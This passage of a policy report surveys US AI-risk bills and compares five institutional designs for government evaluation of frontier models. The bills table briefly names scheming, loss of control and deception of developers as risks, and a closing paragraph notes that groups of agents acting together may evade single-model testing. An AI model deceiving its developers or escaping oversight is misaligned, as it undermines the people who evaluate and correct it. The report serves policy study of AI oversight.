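| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Loss of control, scheming, hostile use, infrastructure and others | Sent to Senate Commerce Committee, September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Licensed independent verifiers | Catastrophic risks, loss of control, deception of developers | Proposed in the House, July 2026 |

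The second bill would also create testbeds with the national laboratories, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). Congress.wiki's *Establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026) lists the bill's status. None of these bills is close to becoming law. House committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). That month Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

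Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date given by Hendrix and Jackson (2026) in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Sponsors would have to start again, with Democrats in control of both chambers. This probably helps Trahan and Gottheimer more than Obernolte, whose party loses its committee chairs. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Trump, who has so far preferred voluntary commitments, could veto whatever passes.

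### The five designs compared

In the table, E marks an entry based mainly on something a government or tester has done or written into an official text. O marks an opinion, which is either an advocate's view or an inference from how the design would work.

| Design | Access to threat data | Independence | Publication | Breadth of risks | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian body with a statute | Needs other agencies (E) | Harder to abolish, still open to orders (O) | Optional under H.R. 9363 (E) | Has changed with ministers' instructions (E) | Can test before release if developers agree (E) |
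| Intelligence agency in the lead | Probably the best (O) | Free of developers' money, close to defence interests (O) | No model results released so far (E) | Cyber only under the current order (E) | 30 days at most for access; actual pace unknown (E) |
| Civilian body with classified partners | Good if partners share (O) | Some risk from defence ties (O) | Britain publishes scores but withholds details (E) | Wide in Britain, with a large budget (E) | Handovers may cause delay (O) |
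| Independent assessors | Good at defence research centres, poor at private firms (O) | Depends on who chooses and pays them (O) | METR and Redwood published within weeks (E) | Wide in the FRONTIER Act, cyber in Liu's plan (O) | An extra step (O) |
| Unit near the head of government | Could ask any agency (O) | Most exposed to politics (O) | White House withheld its framework (E) | Depends on the leader (O) | Warnings can arrive within a day (E) |

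Even the entries marked E often come from one country or one episode. The British entry on breadth, for example, might result more from funding of £66 million a year than from the way the UK Institute works with security agencies. The opinions are concentrated in the column on independence, which advocates argue about most and nobody has measured.

All five designs also focus on individual models. De Mooy points out that many risks now come from groups of agents that share memory, use tools and pass work to one another. The 1,200 agents that used the message board before the Hugging Face attack were such a group, and testing one agent alone might not have revealed what they did together.
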